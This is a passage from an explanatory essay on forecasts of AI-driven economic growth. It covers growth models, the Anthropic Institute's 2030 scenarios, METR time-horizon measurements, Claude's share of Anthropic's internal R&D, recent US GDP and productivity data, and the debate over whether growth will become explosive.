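Two extensions of the model have opposite effects. One adds an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. With this input, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. Growth eventually stops because each new machine has less of the fixed input to work with.

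The other extension lets machines do research. Growth then accelerates without limit once

Γ / (1 − Φ) > 1 − θ,

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the share of production tasks, and θ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. This is Davidson's condition with shares of tasks in place of his α and β. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States, the right-hand side is 3. If machines could do the same share of tasks in research and production, the condition would hold once that share passed 75 percent.

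Faster progress would also raise wages, even where people earn no more than machines, because better technology raises what both produce. But the proof assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which makes bottlenecks much weaker than in the four main scenarios. Korinek and Suh expected fixed inputs to eventually limit both production and research. They did not model the two extensions together.

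Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of an advisory council to the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that after AGI, automated research would sustain economic growth without making it explode. That result depends partly on his assumption that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model, so extra output can't fund faster growth in computing. Output would eventually grow at the same rate as computing power. Wages would be higher on average than before AGI, but they could not rise above the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Labor's share of income would still fall toward zero, because computing power would keep growing and the value of human work would not. The paper describes the long run and gives no dates, so it doesn't settle what happens in the next ten years.

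### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek later worked with Charles Jones and three other economists on scenarios that come closer to Acemoglu's method. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published them as *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). The scenarios cover the United States up to the start of 2030, and in them AI affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. The economists attached no probabilities to the scenarios.

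| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work is done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all people's tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does on its own | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

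These assumptions lead to very different economies:

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
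| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' total earnings are almost exactly the same. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Wages rise sharply for electricians and nursing assistants, because AI doesn't do their work and a richer economy needs more of it.

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. His inputs imply that AI takes over 4.6 percent of tasks, compared with 4 percent in the modest scenario, and the productivity gains are similar. The main difference is that the modest scenario reaches these levels by 2030 instead of taking a full decade.

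The gap between the low and high estimates comes far more from their inputs than from Hulten's theorem. With the extreme scenario's inputs, the theorem gives a rise in TFP of about 15 percent, and the full model gives 13.4 percent. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the share of tasks done with AI rises 7.5-fold, and the gain per task rises about 2.7-fold on the model's logarithmic scale. Together, these increases make the effect 20 times as large, which is also the ratio between the two scenarios' GDP gains.

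Most of the disagreement is about how much work AI will do, and how soon. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. By 2030, that share would have to roughly triple in the modest scenario and rise more than twentyfold in the extreme one.

Faster research adds almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as it raises GDP, and the extra ideas take decades to build up. The model leaves out feedback from research to better AI, so the figure is probably too low. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, several economists who read a draft raised this point. Acemoglu and Restrepo were among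 the readers, though Anthropic did not ask anyone to endorse the conclusions. Some readers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible.

Quadrupling output, rather than raising it by a third, takes more than faster adoption of office software. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, machines can also do all physical work within five years. By their formula, quadrupling output would also require about 3.5 times as much capital as at the start. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

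## What do AI progress and economic data show so far?

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the longest horizon would reach a person's full working year in a little under two years.

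Most of these tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred in other kinds of work.

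The horizons are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

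Time horizons are much shorter when measured on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from scores on a general capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

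### AI's share of AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help build new ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of this work Claude does. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

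*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated it was. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully on its own. These ratings come from the company's own model, and they measure who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done.

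Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

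None of these figures covers physical work such as nursing or construction, or how widely other businesses use AI. Korinek and colleagues' estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all their tasks in mid-2026 is a better guide to the economy as a whole.

### Growth and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, and growth during the quarter itself was about 1.1 percent.

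Quarterly U.S. growth rates vary widely. In 2025 they rose from 0.1 percent in the first quarter to about 4 percent in the second, then fell back to 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, and a single revision added almost a full percentage point.

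Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over a full year, which is less volatile, was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s.

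World growth has not risen sharply either. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, roughly the average since 1900. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so even two extra percentage points of US growth would add only about half a point to world growth.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP because companies spend money on data centers and because businesses that use AI may produce more with the same workers. Only the second effect resembles the process that Davidson and his critics debated.

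If spending on data centers rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in one year, and all of it goes to domestic production, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If spending stays at 2 percent the next year, it adds nothing further to growth. The boost is smaller when companies buy equipment abroad, because the government counts imported chips as investment and then subtracts them as imports.

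Business investment in AI infrastructure and software explains part of the strong third quarter. Brown attributed the upward revision to this investment and to consumer spending. Consumer spending and private investment in buildings, equipment and software together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, faster than GDP, while imports rose.

The most careful review of the wider evidence is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the staff of the US Federal Reserve. It found that investment in data centers had climbed sharply because of current demand for AI and the demand companies expect later. AI use was also growing quickly, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. Prices had risen for software, and for memory chips and other goods that data centers need, by enough to push up overall inflation.

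Effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some signs of change for people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on productivity also appeared small. US productivity growth had risen in recent years, but most of the rise came before generative AI had spread widely, so AI probably didn't start it. AI could still have helped to keep productivity growth high since then, and Carollo and colleagues expect it to have large and lasting effects eventually. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

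A rough calculation shows why AI's effect on productivity would be hard to see so far. If workers use AI for 1.4 percent of their tasks, are 35 percent more productive at those tasks (as in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario) and earn 60 percent of national income, total productivity rises by about 0.3 percent. Spread over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's launch and mid-2026, this total gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, far smaller than an ordinary revision to quarterly GDP. Small measured effects are therefore to be expected at this level of use, whether or not AI later transforms the economy.

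### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, which he defined as a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers can substitute for other inputs. Davidson's view that explosive growth was not close rested partly on this study.

Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for people, several trends should appear before growth exploded. Capital should earn a rising share of income, information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Consumers might also spend more of their budgets on information goods. Most of these signs were missing from US data. Capital's share of income had risen, but slowly, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

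The 2026 figures would change only part of his result. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over a year, which shows no clear acceleration. The data-center boom is raising investment in information technology, one of the signs he looked for, but companies are building partly for demand they expect and may not get.

His tests may also give little warning. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, decades of steady automation can produce ordinary growth until machines take over the last few tasks. Signs that depend on gradual trends would then become clear only when automation is nearly complete.

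### Which forecasts can the data test?

Davidson expected no explosive growth until about the early 2040s. Five years of data fit that forecast but only weakly support it, because nearly every economist would also have predicted no explosive growth in that time. One of his reasons for expecting a 20-year wait was that no large sector was yet growing by 30 percent a year. AI companies are now closer to being such a sector. Carollo and colleagues describe the firms that make AI models as growing extremely fast and as a noticeable part of the software industry's output. These firms are still only part of one industry, so their growth weakens Davidson's reason but does not overturn it.

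Davidson's larger claim, that growth would probably become explosive if AI could do nearly all human work, remains untested because no economy has automated most of its work. Normal growth at 1.4 percent use is almost no evidence about growth at 100 percent. AI progress is better evidence about when such AI might arrive. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized, and was improving faster than he had realized.

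Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year is hard to check for a different reason. If annual growth typically strays 1.5 points from its trend, a ten-year average still has a margin of error of about half a point, so a decade of data could barely distinguish his forecast from no effect. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.1 points a year, which is too small to detect in GDP figures over any reasonable period.

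Both forecasts would be much easier to refute if they were far too low, since several years of 5 percent growth without another obvious cause would count heavily against them. The inputs to Acemoglu's calculation are easier to check than its result. He assumed that AI would take over 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and Korinek and colleagues' estimate of current use is already almost a third of that. Adoption at this pace suggests his figure for the decade may be too low, although people can use AI for part of a task without automating it profitably.

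### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but still think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest first asking how much richer a country will be after 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, roughly their baseline of 4 to 5 percent, while a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent. Since growth would probably pick up gradually, it would have to exceed these averages in later years. If growth were only 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 would require about 6 percent a year after that.

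They agree that a standard growth model can produce an explosion if machines replace workers. Their objection is that the real economy would have to meet five conditions at once:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. If they spend more on messy jobs, scarce materials or services valued for human contact, cheap AI output matters less, as cheap corn does in Benjamin Jones's example.
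3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The first two conditions are the most persuasive, since AI use is still low and spending has shifted away from cheap goods before. The fifth is not strictly necessary for double-digit growth, because Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios reach that rate through very high investment alone.

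Moll and Imas have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument were wrong, since growth of 12 percent in 2032 would contradict the argument but stay below the bet's limit. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent by the start of 2030, implies growth of just under 15 percent per person if the population grows by half a percent. Losing the bet would not mean that explosive growth had arrived, because 15 percent is half of Davidson's threshold and the bet covers only one country.

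Recent forecasts differ enormously:

| Forecaster | Annual growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | 2.5% (US) | Long run |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% as a reasonable baseline | Next 10–15 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% possible | Not specified |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more possible | The decade after his 2024 essay |

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas treat this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase doesn't include a doubling time. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of about 15 percent a year.

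Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Anthropic's figures fit that explanation, since AI has advanced most in software research, where it depends least on the physical world.

The best reply from those who expect faster growth is that bottlenecks have already proved weaker than some economists predicted. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. If computing power were a tight bottleneck, adding AI researchers would hardly speed up progress unless computing power also grew faster. Davidson points out that progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, and he takes this as evidence against strong bottlenecks.

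Under the formula from his exchange with Jones, if researchers and computing each count for half, Jones's tighter bottlenecks allow at most a 1.5-fold speed-up, however much AI labor a company adds. METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up is above that limit, but its range extends down to 1.3, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the bottlenecks are that tight.

Davidson thinks shortages of computing power could still slow AI progress later. He also thinks it "could go either way" whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does all of it. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of the research to make AI progress two to three times faster. With faster research, AI could do most human work sooner, but hospitals, construction companies and power companies would still have to use that AI before it affected GDP.
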